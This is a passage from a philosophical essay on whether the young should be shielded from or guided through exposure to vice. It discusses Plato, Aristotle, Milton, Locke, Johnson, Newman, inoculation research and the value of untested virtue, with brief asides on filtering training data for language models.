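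Plato later took a more generous view of bad people's judgement. In his *Laws* (trans. R. G. Bury, 1926), the main speaker says that a vast number of even extremely wicked people correctly distinguish better men from worse in what they say and think. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that bad people have no pattern of goodness at all, even if they might recognise a good man by reputation and still misjudge him in a business deal.

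### Choosing stories for the young

In Book II of the *Republic*, Socrates plans the education of the guardians, the soldiers and rulers of an ideal city. Their education begins with stories, and he wants the city to supervise the storytellers. Mothers and nurses may tell only approved stories, and he would reject most of the ones they tell now.

Plato wants to keep bad stories from children partly because young minds take impressions most easily, and opinions formed at that age tend to be "indelible and unalterable". Children also can't tell an allegory from a literal account, so a bad story can harm them even if it has a respectable hidden meaning. Stories can also give the young excuses for wrongdoing. Hesiod tells how the god Cronos took revenge on his father Uranus and then suffered at the hands of his own son. Socrates fears that a young man who punishes his own father without limit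 will say he is only following the greatest of the gods. Other stories weaken courage. Mothers who frighten children with tales of gods wandering about at night in disguise make cowards of them, and in Book III Plato asks for sayings that will make future soldiers least likely to fear death.

Truth is not Socrates' main test for which stories the young should hear. He starts their education with fables, which he calls false on the whole but with some truth in them. Even if the story of Cronos were true, he would not have people tell it casually to the young, and he thinks it would be best to say nothing about it. If someone had to tell it, only a very small audience should hear it, sworn to secrecy, after sacrificing a huge animal that is almost impossible to get.

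Gods and heroes, whom children are taught to admire, commit most of the vice Plato objects to in these stories. His argument about excuses would not apply to a story in which a thief whom nobody admires is caught and ashamed. Shorey quotes Augustine's remark that worshippers of such gods look more to what Jupiter did than to what Plato taught. Plato's Socrates lets poets describe people whom a god has punished, provided they explain that the punishment was just and did those people good. Plato therefore cares a great deal about who does wrong in a story and how the poet presents it. A toxicity classifier that scores insults and obscenities could easily pass a politely worded version of the story of Cronos, which Plato most wanted to suppress.

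The weakest part of Plato's argument is the claim that early opinions can't be changed. Socrates and his friends grew up with Homer and Hesiod, can quote them from memory, and reject what the poets say about the gods. Plato could answer that philosophers are exceptions and most Athenians never question such stories. That is plausible, but it would mean only that early opinions are hard to change.

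Plato expects this education mainly to produce resistance to vice. In Book IV, he compares the guardians to wool. Dyers choose white wool and prepare it carefully before dyeing it, so that washing won't remove the colour. Education should fix right beliefs about what to fear in the same way, so that pleasure, pain, fear and desire can't wash them out. Milton thought that people become pure through trial, but Plato thinks that how they come through a trial depends largely on how they were prepared for it.

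### Aristotle on habit and indecent speech

Plato's student Aristotle explained how this early preparation might work. In the second book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that people acquire virtues of character by habit and intellectual virtues mostly by teaching. Jonas (2023), in *Plato on the Universality of the Intellectual and Moral Virtues*, traces this distinction back to the *Republic*.

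Aristotle argues that the virtues of character do not come by nature, because habit can't change what a thing does by nature. Nobody can train a stone to rise by throwing it upwards ten thousand times. People are born with only the capacity for virtue and develop it through practice, as builders learn by building and lyre players by playing. Practice can also form bad character, just as people who build badly become bad builders. He concludes that the habits people form from childhood make all the difference.

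Aristotle's account of habit counts against practising vice but not against hearing about it. It also implies that good character requires some difficulty, because people become brave or cowardly through what they do in the face of danger. A child whose parents removed every danger would have no chance to become brave. But a child can practise courage without any acquaintance with cruelty or fraud, so the account supports Milton less than it may seem to.

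In the last chapter of Book VII of the *Politics*, Aristotle says lawmakers should banish indecent speech from the city. He especially wants the young kept from hearing or using it, because he thinks people who speak lightly of shameful acts are closer to committing them. He also objects to indecent pictures, and would keep the young away from comedies and abusive verse until they are old enough to join the men at public meals and drink wine. By then, he thinks, education will protect them from the harm these can do.

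Aristotle cites the tragic actor Theodorus, who never let anyone, not even a minor actor, appear on stage before him, because audiences grow fond of the voices they hear first. Aristotle thinks people likewise love whatever they meet first, so he wants to keep the young unfamiliar with everything bad, especially anything that involves vice or malice.

Aristotle's claim that speaking lightly of shameful things leads to doing them is empirical, and he supports it only with general experience. It is much more plausible for contemptuous or playful talk than for sober description. Boys who joke every day about humiliating a classmate may well find it easier to humiliate him. But a nurse who describes an assault to the police is not speaking lightly, and Aristotle's argument gives no reason to think she becomes more likely to assault anyone. Plato has a related worry about children who imitate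 bad characters, which is relevant to whether training an AI on a text is like reading it.

### Who selects, and by what knowledge

Somebody has to decide what the young may hear. Socrates says that a city's founders should set the patterns that stories must follow and leave poets to compose the stories. In Book IV he says that rulers need knowledge of what is good for the whole city, and that this knowledge belongs to the city's smallest class. But the rulers acquire it through an education that somebody with the same knowledge must already have selected. Plato avoids this problem by imagining wise founders, whom parents, school boards and developers of language models do not have.

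A defender can reply that someone always chooses the stories children hear. If the city does not, children will hear whatever their nurses happen to know, and there is no reason to think those stories will be better. Adults also don't need a complete science of the good to know that a four-year-old should not hear a detailed account of torture. This reply justifies selection where nearly everyone agrees, but Plato would also suppress stories about the gods that his neighbours honoured in their festivals. Milton's complaint that such a city must also license every song and guitar applies to this larger programme.

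Mistakes in selection are also hard to notice, because pupils who have never heard a banned story can't point out that the ban was foolish. Plato comes close to admitting this in the *Laws*, where he says that a city without experience of good and bad men can't become fully civilised, and can't safeguard its laws if its citizens hold them only from habit and not from conviction. He therefore allows some citizens to visit other cities, whether well or badly governed, to look for exceptionally wise people and bring back reasons to confirm good laws and amend faulty ones. Mill's worry about dead dogma is much the same as Plato's worry about laws held only from habit.

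These inspectors must be highly reputed and over fifty, and they must stop at sixty. Nobody under forty may go abroad. An inspector who returns corrupted may not associate with anyone. If he disobeys and a court convicts him of meddling with education and the laws, he is put to death. Plato therefore lets the city correct its selection, but only through people who have met what it keeps out. The precautions also show how little he trusts the dye to hold, even in distinguished men after fifty years of good upbringing.

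### Whether late observation can repair the gap

Plato needs early impressions to last, or selecting stories would achieve little, but this is hard to reconcile with his need for early innocence to wear off so that his judge does not remain gullible. For example, Socrates wants children to hear that no citizen has ever quarrelled with another. If that belief is as hard to remove as he says, a child who learns it will judge lawsuits poorly as an adult. If it fades as soon as he sees his neighbours in court, the horror of quarrelling it was meant to create may fade too.

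The best solution is to separate what people care about from what they expect. Someone may learn that betrayal is common and still find it disgusting, as many adults do. But Plato does not explain why a late education should change only the expectations. A young person who discovers that his teachers lied about quarrels may also start to doubt what they told him about honesty.

Shorey's note on the passage quotes George Eliot's novel *Adam Bede*, which discusses the common idea that a higher nature fully understands a lower one. Eliot thinks the higher nature has to learn this "by a good deal of hard experience". Plato would agree that it has to learn, but the word "hard" matters, because watching swindlers in court may teach less than losing one's savings to one. Research on distrust gives Plato's view some support. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* mentions earlier research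 in which distrustful people were worse at detecting deception, possibly because they had less experience of deceptive situations. If so, trusting people can learn from meeting liars, though they may be harmed in the process.

A gullible young man may also harm other people. A city can avoid making him a judge, but he may still trust the wrong person with his family's money or his children. Plato's remedy works for offices that a city can reserve for the old, but it is less useful for judgements that everyone has to make at twenty.

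LibreTexts' *Doctors and Judges*, a teaching commentary by Douglas Drabkin, raises a different objection. Patients in drug treatment need to trust that their counsellors know what they are going through, and perhaps, similarly, people who used to be unjust would make the best judges. Plato's argument about the cunning man doesn't answer this, because that man is still unjust, whereas a reformed swindler has been both dishonest and honest. To exclude the reformed swindler, Plato has to claim that early injustice does permanent damage, and Drabkin asks whether there is any reason to believe that.

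In Book VII of the Republic, Plato says that habit and exercise can implant the virtues other than wisdom later in life, which suggests that people can recover. But he also describes a clever rogue whose sharp mind serves evil, and says the man would have seen the truth just as sharply if someone had cut away his attachment to sensual pleasures in youth. The safest conclusion is that reform is possible but early prevention is easier. That would allow a city to appoint reformed offenders as judges, but not to raise children as offenders in the hope that they will reform, since many would not. A counsellor's job depends more than a judge's on winning the trust of the person in front of him.

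### Late observation and guidance

Plato's plan in the *Republic* differs from guided exposure. The old judge eventually studies vice, but without a guide. He looks at real offenders and relies on the character his upbringing has already formed. Guided exposure would let people meet vice earlier, before they can judge it alone.

The *Laws* comes closer to guidance, because younger people learn about foreign customs, good and bad, from people who have already judged them. Official envoys to the great religious festivals return home and teach the young that other cities' institutions are inferior to their own. A returning inspector reports to a council that meets daily before sunrise, where each senior member brings a companion between thirty and forty years old. These younger men study what the elders approve. Shorey also mentions Plato's half-serious proposal in the *Laws* to test character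 safely by exposing people to a little temptation at supervised drinking parties.

Plato would therefore keep vice away from the young and let adults learn about it by observation, with some guidance. A defender of guided exposure can agree with him about adults, but would let a child hear the story of Cronos from a teacher who explains why Cronos was wrong. Plato's remark about allegory suggests he would object because he thinks a child will remember the story and miss the interpretation. Teachers and psychologists can test whether children really do this.

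## The case for showing vice with guidance

Plato wanted young people to wait years before studying vice. John Locke, Samuel Johnson and John Henry Newman thought young people need to learn about it sooner, from a guide who has already judged it. Each gave the guide a different job.

### Locke's tutor

Locke's *Some Thoughts Concerning Education*, from the 1690s, gives a private tutor the job of teaching a boy about vice. As the study guide SparkNotes summarises it, the tutor must know the world well enough to teach the boy the "ways, humors, follies, cheats and faults" of his age and country. Otherwise, these may surprise, dazzle and corrupt the boy when he leaves his father's house. The tutor talks to him about the world outside and occasionally tells tragic or ridiculous stories about men whose vices ruined them. He keeps the boy's own weaknesses in mind to avoid suggesting vices the boy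 might try.

Locke's tutor mainly controls when the boy learns about vice and how much he is told. The boy hears how cheats flatter rich young men before any cheat has flattered him. A tutor can speak freely about drunkenness to a boy who dislikes wine, and more carefully to one who already drinks. Milton's argument requires someone to fit the trial to the person, which a tutor can do for one pupil but a teacher mostly can't do for thirty.

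A boy raised on stories of vice ending in ruin may stop trusting his tutor when he later meets a prosperous cheat. Plato's tale that no citizen has ever quarrelled with another carries the same risk. Stories about vice therefore have to reflect, at least roughly, how often it pays.

### Johnson's novelist

Novelists never meet their readers, so they can't adjust a story to each one. Johnson, in *The Rambler No. 4*, an essay of March 1750, worries about this because he thinks "the Young, the Ignorant, and the Idle" are the main readers of the new realistic fiction and learn from it how to behave. The older romances were fairly harmless, since nobody compared his own life with that of a knight fighting giants. But young readers of the new fiction read about a hero who lives much as they do, and hope to copy his success.

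Milton wanted people to read "promiscuously", but Johnson uses the same word as a criticism. If a novel describes the world promiscuously, he can't see why reading it is any safer or more useful than looking at the world directly. He says that what people call knowledge of the world makes men cunning much more often than good. He thinks a novel should instead give readers "the Power of counteracting Fraud without the Temptation to practise it", through scenes he calls "mock Encounters", in which the young learn to defend themselves.

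Johnson accepts that novelists have to show vice, but says it "should always disgust". He wants readers to hate its malice and despise its mean tricks. He objects to characters who mix great faults with great charm, because readers who like them stop minding their faults. He also thinks some characters should not be portrayed at all.

This rule fits badly with his purpose. Swindlers seldom seem disgusting when their victims first meet them, and a reader who knows only repulsive villains may trust a pleasant man who offers an investment. Johnson has a fair answer, since he forbids only charm that reconciles the reader to vice. A novelist could let a seducer charm the heroine for two hundred pages and then show the letters in which he laughs at her. Readers would learn that such men are charming and that they use their charm to deceive. However, a reader who stops before the letters will see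 only the charm.

### Newman's university

Newman, a Catholic priest who helped found a university in Dublin in the 1850s, wrote about older students and books not written to instruct them. His *Discourse 9. Duties of the Church towards Knowledge*, from *The Idea of a University*, answers an imagined Catholic who wants to replace secular literature with a pure Christian one. Newman replies that literature records what human beings are like, and human beings sin, so "a sinless Literature of sinful man" is a contradiction in terms. He grants that someone might compile something nobler, but says that students who read it would no longer be studying human beings, and that their teachers shouldn't pretend otherwise.

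He also makes the practical argument that a university prepares people for the world, and nobody learns to swim in rough water by staying out of it. A student who has read only the lives of the saints will meet newspapers, novels, theatres and political speeches the day after he leaves, with no trained taste and no rule for telling "the precious from the vile". His teachers will have kept from him Homer, Cervantes and Shakespeare, who would have partly educated him, and will have succeeded only in "making the world his University".

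Newman's guide is the Church, which he wants to be present in secular schools. He is stricter than the comparison with swimming suggests. He would give the Church authority over the choice of books because literature wins people over by charm rather than argument, though he admits this authority would be tyrannical if literature worked only by reason and fact. He also allows a selected literature for the young, and "even for the middle or lower classes". But when he does admit a book, he leaves its text alone and relies on teaching to supply the judgement, whereas Johnson wants the judgement built into the story. A developer who labels a toxic passage instead of rewriting it, as Johnson might prefer, is therefore closer to Newman.

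### The argument they share

Locke, Johnson and Newman disagree about method, but they all rely on something like the following argument:

1. Young people will meet vice when they leave home or school, whatever their teachers do.
2. If they know nothing about it, other people can easily deceive or dazzle them.
3. If they first meet it alone, it may attract them.
4. A guide can pass on the knowledge without the attraction.
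5. A guide should therefore show them vice before they have to face it alone.

Plato would accept the danger of deception for a time, and Milton would say that the attraction is part of why the exposure is useful. The fourth premise needs the most support. It is plausible when a pupil can easily learn about a vice without feeling its appeal, as when a child learns how a pyramid scheme works from a diagram of who pays whom. It is less plausible when the appeal is what the pupil most needs to understand. Someone who knows only that gambling is foolish lacks the most useful fact about it, which is that a near miss feels like progress.

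A guide can describe that feeling without producing it, as a doctor describes a symptom. Whether a description prepares people well enough, and whether the warning lasts after the lesson, are empirical questions.

### Inoculation experiments

In 1961 the psychologists William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested whether showing people a weakened attack on one of their beliefs, together with a reply to it, would help them withstand a stronger attack later. This idea, now called inoculation theory, is loosely modeled on how a vaccine prepares the body for a virus.

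The researchers needed beliefs that nobody had challenged, and they found them in health advice. *Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978) lists four: that people should brush their teeth after every meal, that mental illness is not contagious, that penicillin has been a great benefit, and that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray. At least three-quarters of the students the researchers surveyed chose 15 on a scale where 15 meant complete agreement.

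Then, to prepare, some students worked with arguments supporting the belief, while others worked with arguments against it and refutations of those arguments. Two days later, both groups read a stronger attack on the belief. The researchers also measured agreement with beliefs they had attacked without preparing the students, and with beliefs they had left alone.

Agreement averaged 12.62 without an attack and 6.64 after an attack with no preparation. Preparing people with supporting arguments raised the post-attack average only to 7.39, while preparing them with refuted counterarguments raised it to about 10.3. Refutation therefore prevented about three-fifths of the drop in agreement, and supporting arguments prevented about an eighth.

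The supporting arguments had looked more effective before the attack because they raised agreement the most, to above 14. Agreement fell after the attack, which Vinson says researchers call the "paper tiger" effect. A teacher who tested pupils just after the lesson would have chosen the less effective method.

McGuire's explanation, which resembles Mill's account of dead dogma, is that people protect their beliefs by avoiding arguments against them, so they stay confident but have no practice in replying. Reasons for brushing one's teeth seem too obvious to study, but an objection makes people realise they might need a defence. The large drop among unprepared students supports Mill's claim that people who have never heard the objections to a belief give it up easily.

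These experiments tested beliefs, not character. Nobody checked whether the students kept brushing their teeth, and the attacks gave them arguments for changing their minds but no reward for doing so. A clerk alone with an open till is tempted by the money, usually without anyone having argued that he should take it. The results are more relevant to Johnson's hope of preparing readers against deception than to any hope of making them honest.

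Fransen, Mollen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 679 Dutch students in *Sixty Years Later* (2023). The students read essays about antibiotics and about investing in education, then read an attack two to seven days later. Agreement fell by 1.40 points after inoculation, 2.40 after supporting arguments and 2.22 with no preparation. The pattern held, but the benefit was much smaller than in 1961. The inoculated students began slightly below the unprepared ones, perhaps because the essays had raised some doubts, and finished only 0.6 of a point above them. On antibiotics alone, inoculation was not significantly better than no preparation.

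The difference may partly be because people have become used to hearing these beliefs debated. In a pilot test by Fransen and colleagues, none of the original health beliefs they tried reached 13, their minimum score for a truism. Vinson also describes a 1978 experiment by Pryor and Steinfatt in which supporting arguments worked as well as refutations for strongly held beliefs, possibly because the students already knew the arguments on both sides. If so, showing pupils a refuted objection helps most when they have never heard one, like Locke's boy when he leaves home.

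A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, had similar results. Fransen and colleagues report that Banas and Rains (2010) found inoculation more effective than no preparation by 0.21 in Cohen's f (0.10 is usually considered small and 0.25 medium), or roughly two-fifths of a standard deviation. Its advantage over supporting arguments was 0.11, about half as much, and only around half the experiments made that comparison. Banas and Rains left out all of McGuire's own work because he had reported too few statistics.

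Recent work applies inoculation to misinformation, with mixed results. In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024) warned people about dubious expert messages and refuted them in advance. The warning discouraged people from choosing unreliable news but failed to neutralise the misinformation. In that experiment, guidance seems to have worked mainly by keeping people away from unreliable sources, which is closer to exclusion than to what Newman had in mind.

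Many current programmes teach people to spot general techniques of manipulation, as Locke's tutor teaches the boy about kinds of cheats. Fransen and colleagues think such programmes often help people recognise fake news, but warn that a message may still influence people who recognise it as misleading. A guide could therefore make people better at recognising manipulation without making them much better at resisting it.

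### Is a reported error a real one?

Mill would say that pupils who hear an error only from its opponent don't really know it, which is why he wanted them to hear it from people who believed it. The essays in these experiments are close to what he complained about. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961), the refuting essays opened with the claim that the belief was obviously true and the attacks on it misguided, then mentioned two objections and answered both.

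This follow-up experiment, with 168 students, gives Mill some support. Seeing two objections refuted prepared students for those objections but not for new ones. When the later attack used the objections they had seen refuted, agreement averaged 12.16, close to the 12.44 of students who had faced no attack. When it used two new objections, agreement averaged 9.96, almost the same as the 9.94 of students with no preparation.

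Other results give more support to guided exposure. When McGuire added supporting arguments to the refutations, agreement after new objections stayed at about 11.2. In another experiment, described by Vinson, students faced new objections a week after the preparation. Their agreement was 8.70, compared with 5.73 for unprepared students. McGuire thought that the prepared students had learned their belief could be attacked and spent the week looking for reasons to hold it.

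Practice also seems to help people answer unfamiliar arguments. In the 1961 experiment with Papageorgis, students who read ready-made refutations held on to their beliefs better than those who had to write their own, with scores of about 11.3 and 9.3. But in a later experiment that Vinson reports, where the attack raised new objections, the students who had written refutations did better than those who had read them. A teacher who wants pupils to cope with unforeseen arguments therefore has a reason to make them answer some objections themselves, even when no sincere opponent is present.

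None of these experiments compared a teacher's summary with a real believer, so Mill's demand remains untested. They also don't show whether people understood their beliefs better or gave up false ones, because McGuire measured only whether a belief survived. McGuire wrote the essays as propaganda and told the students so afterwards. Doctors no longer advise a yearly chest X-ray for everyone, so a student protected by the refutations in 1961 would have been slower to accept a correct objection. A sect could use the same method on its members. For Mill, then, a guide must also let pupils conclude that the guide is wrong. Newman's students have some chance of doing so when they read Shakespeare for themselves, but readers of a novel that always makes vice disgusting have very little.

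### Does guidance remove the trial?

Milton would object that a guide who removes the attraction of vice also removes the trial. Johnson's readers, who learn to defeat fraud without feeling tempted to commit it, would have what Milton called a blank virtue.

Inoculation research suggests that it would be a mistake for a guide to try to remove everything unsettling. McGuire thought that supporting arguments failed because they didn't make students feel that their belief was in danger. According to Vinson, McGuire later found that more threatening preparation produced more resistance, and that supporting arguments worked less well if students had been reassured first. But feeling that a belief is under threat is different from being drawn to a vice. A student who reads an attack on toothbrushing presumably wants to find an answer to it, whereas someone who is tempted would often prefer not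 to find one.

Milton can hardly object to a guide's company, since he gave Guyon one in the cave of riches. A father might let his teenage daughter go to a party where others are drinking, while he stays in the next room. She still faces the temptation, and he can limit the harm. But if she refuses a drink, it may be because he would notice. To find out what she does alone, he eventually has to go home and accept that she may drink. Newman seems to expect something like this, because he describes life in this world as a trial for which education can only prepare people.

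The strength of the objection depends on why temptation matters. If it matters because it makes people stronger, a moderate temptation under supervision might do that, as light weights do for someone new to lifting. But if it matters because people deserve credit only for resisting something that could have overcome them, a guide who makes the temptation safer also reduces the credit they deserve.

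## Whether untested virtue is worth less

Suppose Ines and Clara keep the books for two small firms and have exactly the same dispositions, so whatever one would want, fear or do in a given situation, the other would too. When Ines is behind with her rent, a supplier offers her a share of the proceeds if she passes his inflated invoices. She wants the money, thinks about it for an evening, and refuses. Nobody ever makes Clara such an offer. Is Clara's honesty worth less than Ines's?

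People who say untested virtue is worth less could mean that testing reveals virtue, which would give Ines's employer a reason to trust her that Clara's employer lacks. They could mean that testing produces virtue, in which case the evening made Ines more honest than Clara. Or they could mean that tested virtue deserves more credit, so that Ines merits more praise even if the two women are still equally honest.

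*Areopagitica* conflates some of these claims. Milton is describing how virtue is produced when he says that trial purifies people. He is talking about credit when he says that God kept a "provoking object" almost always before Adam's eyes, and that Adam's merit and "the praise of his abstinence" lay in this. He also says that Adam would have been a mere puppet without the freedom to choose. But freedom doesn't require a provoking object. Clara, for example, was free to forge an invoice on any working day, though she never did.

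### Eve's argument and Adam's reply

More than twenty years after *Areopagitica*, Milton gave a similar argument to Eve in *Paradise Lost*, his epic about the Fall. In Book IX she suggests that she and Adam work in different parts of the garden, because they talk too much when they are together. Adam is uneasy because an angel has warned them of an enemy who would prefer to find them apart. Eve is hurt that he doubts her firmness. She asks what faith, love and virtue are if they are "unassaid" (untested) and have never stood without outside help. The Milton Reading Room's note *And what is Faith, Love, Vertue unassaid* connects her question with the "cloistered virtue" of *Areopagitica*.

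Adam has already said that even an unsuccessful tempter insults the person he tempts by supposing she can be corrupted. Eve's answer is about credit. She says the insult falls on the tempter, while those who resist him gain double honour, inner peace and favour from Heaven. Adam then tells her not to look for temptation, because "Trial will come unsought." He says she should prove her obedience before her constancy, and asks who can know of her constancy, or vouch for it, without having seen her tempted.

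Adam therefore accepts that testing reveals virtue, but denies that this is a reason to seek a test. His reply is good for most people, who will meet plenty of temptation anyway and only add to their risks by seeking more. It is less convincing if the first trial is likely to be very hard, and Adam himself partly withdraws it. He tells Eve to go if she thinks they might be more complacent when an unsought trial comes than she is now, with the warning fresh in her mind. Eve takes this as permission, leaves, meets the serpent, and eats the fruit.

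Milton may not have changed his mind. He never said that everyone passes, and his Adam still insists that God left the will free. But the episode counts against treating temptation as a harmless test of character, since the trial meant to display Eve's innocence destroyed it. Her failure also doesn't prove that she lacked virtue beforehand. Adam describes them both as firm yet able to swerve, and says the danger is mistaking what only looks good for what is good. Eve knew about deceit only from a warning. A defender of exclusion could say that she would have been safe if she had stayed with Adam, but if trial comes unsought, the serpent would have found her on another day.

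### What a test reveals

If Ines and Clara are alike, Clara's untested honesty is no worse than Ines's, but her employer knows less about it. A firm choosing one of them to hold the keys to the safe could reasonably choose Ines, so untested virtue can be worth less to the people who have to rely on it. They have a reason to test Clara or supervise her for a while, but not to think less of her.

A single test reveals little about a person's character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) calls it reckless to attribute a virtue to someone based on one action, or even several similar ones, especially without knowing the person's reasons. Ines's employer can see that she refused the supplier, but not whether she did so out of honesty or because she suspected a trap.

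The Christian writer C. S. Lewis thought that resisting temptation teaches people about themselves. In a passage of *Mere Christianity* (1952), which *C. S. Lewis Daily* (2023) reprints, he argues that good people do know what temptation means. He compares temptation to a wind, whose strength people learn by walking against it, not by lying down. A man who gives in after five minutes doesn't know what the temptation would have been like an hour later. Lewis therefore thinks bad people know very little about badness, because they have lived "a sheltered life by always giving in". He considers Christ the only man who fully knows what temptation is, because Christ never gave in.

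If Lewis is right, people can learn something important about vice from the inside without practising it. But his argument covers only the strength of temptation, and people who yield learn other things. A man who gambles away a month's wages learns what it is like to explain this to his wife, which he would not have learned by standing outside the casino for an hour and going home. The argument also doesn't apply to Clara, who has resisted nothing and may badly misjudge how strongly a bribe would attract her. She would do well to find out, but that is knowledge of herself, and Ines was honest before she had it.

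### Self-control and temperance

Aristotle thought it was better to have no bad desires than to resist them. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that a temperate man has neither excessive nor bad appetites, while a self-controlled (or "continent") man must have bad ones. In a later chapter, *Continence and incontinence not identical with keeping and breaking a resolution*, he adds that neither man acts against reason for the sake of bodily pleasure, but only the self-controlled man would enjoy what reason forbids. For example, a self-controlled husband wants to have an affair but doesn't, while a temperate husband doesn't want one. Aristotle thinks the temperate man has the better character because his desires agree with his reason.

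Long's *Temptation and Easy Virtue* offers a strong reply to anyone who measures virtue by struggle. It describes a man who wants all day to kidnap people and torture them in his basement, and who always manages not to. If struggle made people virtuous, he would be more virtuous than nearly everyone. Someone who learned that a neighbour was like this might credit his restraint, but would hardly admire his character more than before.

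However, Aristotle's distinction doesn't settle the case of Ines and Clara, because Clara, unlike his temperate man, would have wanted the money too. By his standard both women are self-controlled about bribes, though Clara hasn't had to control herself yet. A temperate person may also have been tested, like an official who has turned down a hundred bribes without wanting any of them.

The philosopher Philippa Foot drew a distinction that comes closer to their case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a very poor woman who returns a full purse she saw someone drop does something especially admirable, because her circumstances make it hard. She earns no extra admiration if it is hard because of a flaw in her character, such as a desire to keep what isn't hers. Ines was behind with her rent, so at least part of her difficulty came from her circumstances, and she did something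 admirable that Clara has not done. But Clara would have done it too. If only one of two equally strong swimmers has ever pulled a child out of a river, people rightly thank her, but they don't conclude that the other swims less well.

Temperance isn't always the absence of temptation, either. Long points out that Aristotle's brave man feels fear, and argues that he should. Someone who runs into a burning building to save a stranger is right to be afraid, because they could lose something valuable. Similarly, an officer who has to tell families that their sons have died should feel some reluctance, and one who loved the job would alarm us. If Ines refuses the bribe and her children go without winter coats, she gives up something worth having, unlike the would-be torturer who refrains, so her pain at refusing isn't a defect.

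### Credit for what someone would have done

Long argues that people who feel no temptation now can still deserve credit, either for past struggles that formed their character or for what they would do if temptation came. He quotes the *Magna Moralia*, a work possibly by Aristotle, which calls the temperate man also self-controlled because he could master bad appetites if they arose.

Spelman (2010) defends a more general theory of this kind in a thesis on moral luck. The philosopher Thomas Nagel noticed that it seems wrong to judge people for what they can't control, yet most of what they do depends on such things. Spelman proposes judging people by what they would have done. Whether a crooked supplier telephones Ines or Clara is a matter of luck, so on this theory they deserve equal credit.

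The theory implies that a third bookkeeper, who would have accepted the bribe but was never offered one, deserves as much blame as one who took the money. Many people will resist this, though it is easier to accept if blame is separate from punishment, since a court has good reasons to punish only thefts that happened. A more modest view avoids the difficulty by holding that Ines and Clara have equally good characters, but only Ines has done something that deserves credit.

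Psychologists have asked ordinary people about similar cases. *Most people do not "value the struggle"* (McManus, Padilla Fong and colleagues, 2024) describes Gabriella and Katy, who each find a wallet full of cash and return it. Gabriella is tempted to steal the money but resists, while Katy is never tempted. When the researchers repeated earlier work with cases like this, 74% to 78% of participants judged the tempted person less virtuous. They then asked other people to invent situations in which overcoming a temptation would seem better than never feeling it, and built ten new cases from the answers. Even with these, 72% to 75% judged the tempted person less virtuous.

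*When the Spirit Is Willing, but the Flesh Is Weak* (Starmans and Bloom, 2016) found that children aged three to eight prefer the person without immoral desires, but that adults prefer the one who overcomes them. The wording of the stories may explain the disagreement. In one of Starmans and Bloom's stories, as McManus and colleagues recount it, two children have promised to tidy up their toys. Adults may have found one of them a little cold, since her reason for not being tempted to go outside is that she doesn't like playing there with her friends.

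Surveys can't establish which person is better. They also don't test the case of Ines and Clara, because Gabriella and Katy have different desires. Participants who marked Gabriella down probably took her temptation as a sign of what she might do another time. If so, their answers don't show how much credit a person deserves for resisting temptation.

### A will with nothing to overcome

In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant describes a divine or "holy" will that no temptation could move. Such a will agrees with the moral law by its own nature, so it needs no commands, and Kant says that "ought is here out of place". If virtue were worthless without a trial, this perfectly good will would be worth less than the will of an alcoholic struggling to stay sober.

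A defender of trial can say that a holy will is good but earns no credit, because it has achieved nothing. This is reasonable, but a defender who says it separates credit from goodness, as Augustine did with his saints, and concedes that goodness doesn't require temptation. The holy will is weaker evidence that human beings can be good without temptation, because it can't go wrong, as Clara could.

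On Long's reading, Kant claims only that testing reveals virtue, because we can be more confident that someone acted from duty when duty and desire conflict. A shopkeeper who gives honest change when honesty also brings in customers may be acting from duty, but nobody can easily tell. Long thinks it is a mistake to take Kant to mean, as readers often do, that an action has moral worth only if the person had to overcome a contrary desire.

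### Hick on virtue that people have earned

The best argument that tested virtue is worth more comes from the philosopher of religion John Hick, who wanted to explain why a good and all-powerful God would allow evil. *Soul-making and social progress* (Hemmingsen, 2019) sets out his argument. Hick thinks that a perfectly good being could be free to sin and never do it. It would act well when nothing tempted it and resist whenever something did. So he thinks God could have made people good from the start.

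Hick believes God had a reason not to create people already virtuous. He says that virtues people form through their own right decisions "in situations of challenge and temptation" are intrinsically more valuable than virtues God creates in them "ready made". Hick calls the process of forming virtues through such decisions soul-making. It requires something to overcome, so God had to allow some evil.

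Suppose someone made an exact copy of Ines on the morning after she refused the bribe. The copy has her honesty, her memories and her unpaid rent, but has never refused anything. Many people would agree with Hick that the copy deserves no credit for turning the supplier down. It is much harder to see why the copy's honesty should be less valuable than Ines's, since it would lead her to do the same things for the same reasons. Hick has no argument that it is less valuable. He calls his view a "basic value-judgment" and can only hope that others find it compelling.

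Hemmingsen accepts the judgement for the sake of argument but objects to its consequences. In Hemmingsen's example, moral growth is measured from 0 to 100, and children in a just society start at 20 because of how that society is organised. If the value of virtue depends on how much of it a person has earned, these children will end up with less valuable virtue than children who started at 0, and Hick ought to oppose the reforms that gave them their advantage. If all earned virtue is equally valuable, God could have started everyone at 99 and let them earn the last point, and most of the suffering in the world would have been pointless.

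This is a serious problem for Hick, who needs earned virtue to be valuable enough to outweigh the world's evils. Someone who thinks only that hard-won honesty deserves a little more admiration can escape it by saying that parents should still give their children a good start, because it matters more that children are kind than that they deserve praise for it. But then making people's virtue more praiseworthy is a poor reason to expose them to vice. A mother who arranged for a friend to offer her son stolen goods, so that his honesty would be worth more, would have misunderstood why his honesty matters.

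### Whether trial makes people better

The evening may have made the next offer easier for Ines to refuse, or led her to think of herself as a person who doesn't take bribes. If so, Clara's honesty is now weaker than Ines's, because Clara has missed some practice. But trials probably don't affect everyone in the same way. Ines may also have learned how easy stealing would be, and may spend the next year thinking about the money. Hemmingsen remarks that a lot of suffering and evil seems to hinder moral growth.

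*The continence of virtue* gives a reason to expect some benefit from temptation. It rejects Aristotle's sharp distinction between virtue and self-control, and treats virtue as self-control that has matured through practice. In its main example, Jim and Jack each wake up on a Sunday and remember promising to drive their mothers to visit a friend in hospital. Both would rather stay in bed, but both get up. Jim is content with that. Jack also wants to become someone who does such things gladly, and he treats the morning as a step towards it. If people improve this way, the same temptation could make Jack better and leave Jim much as he was.

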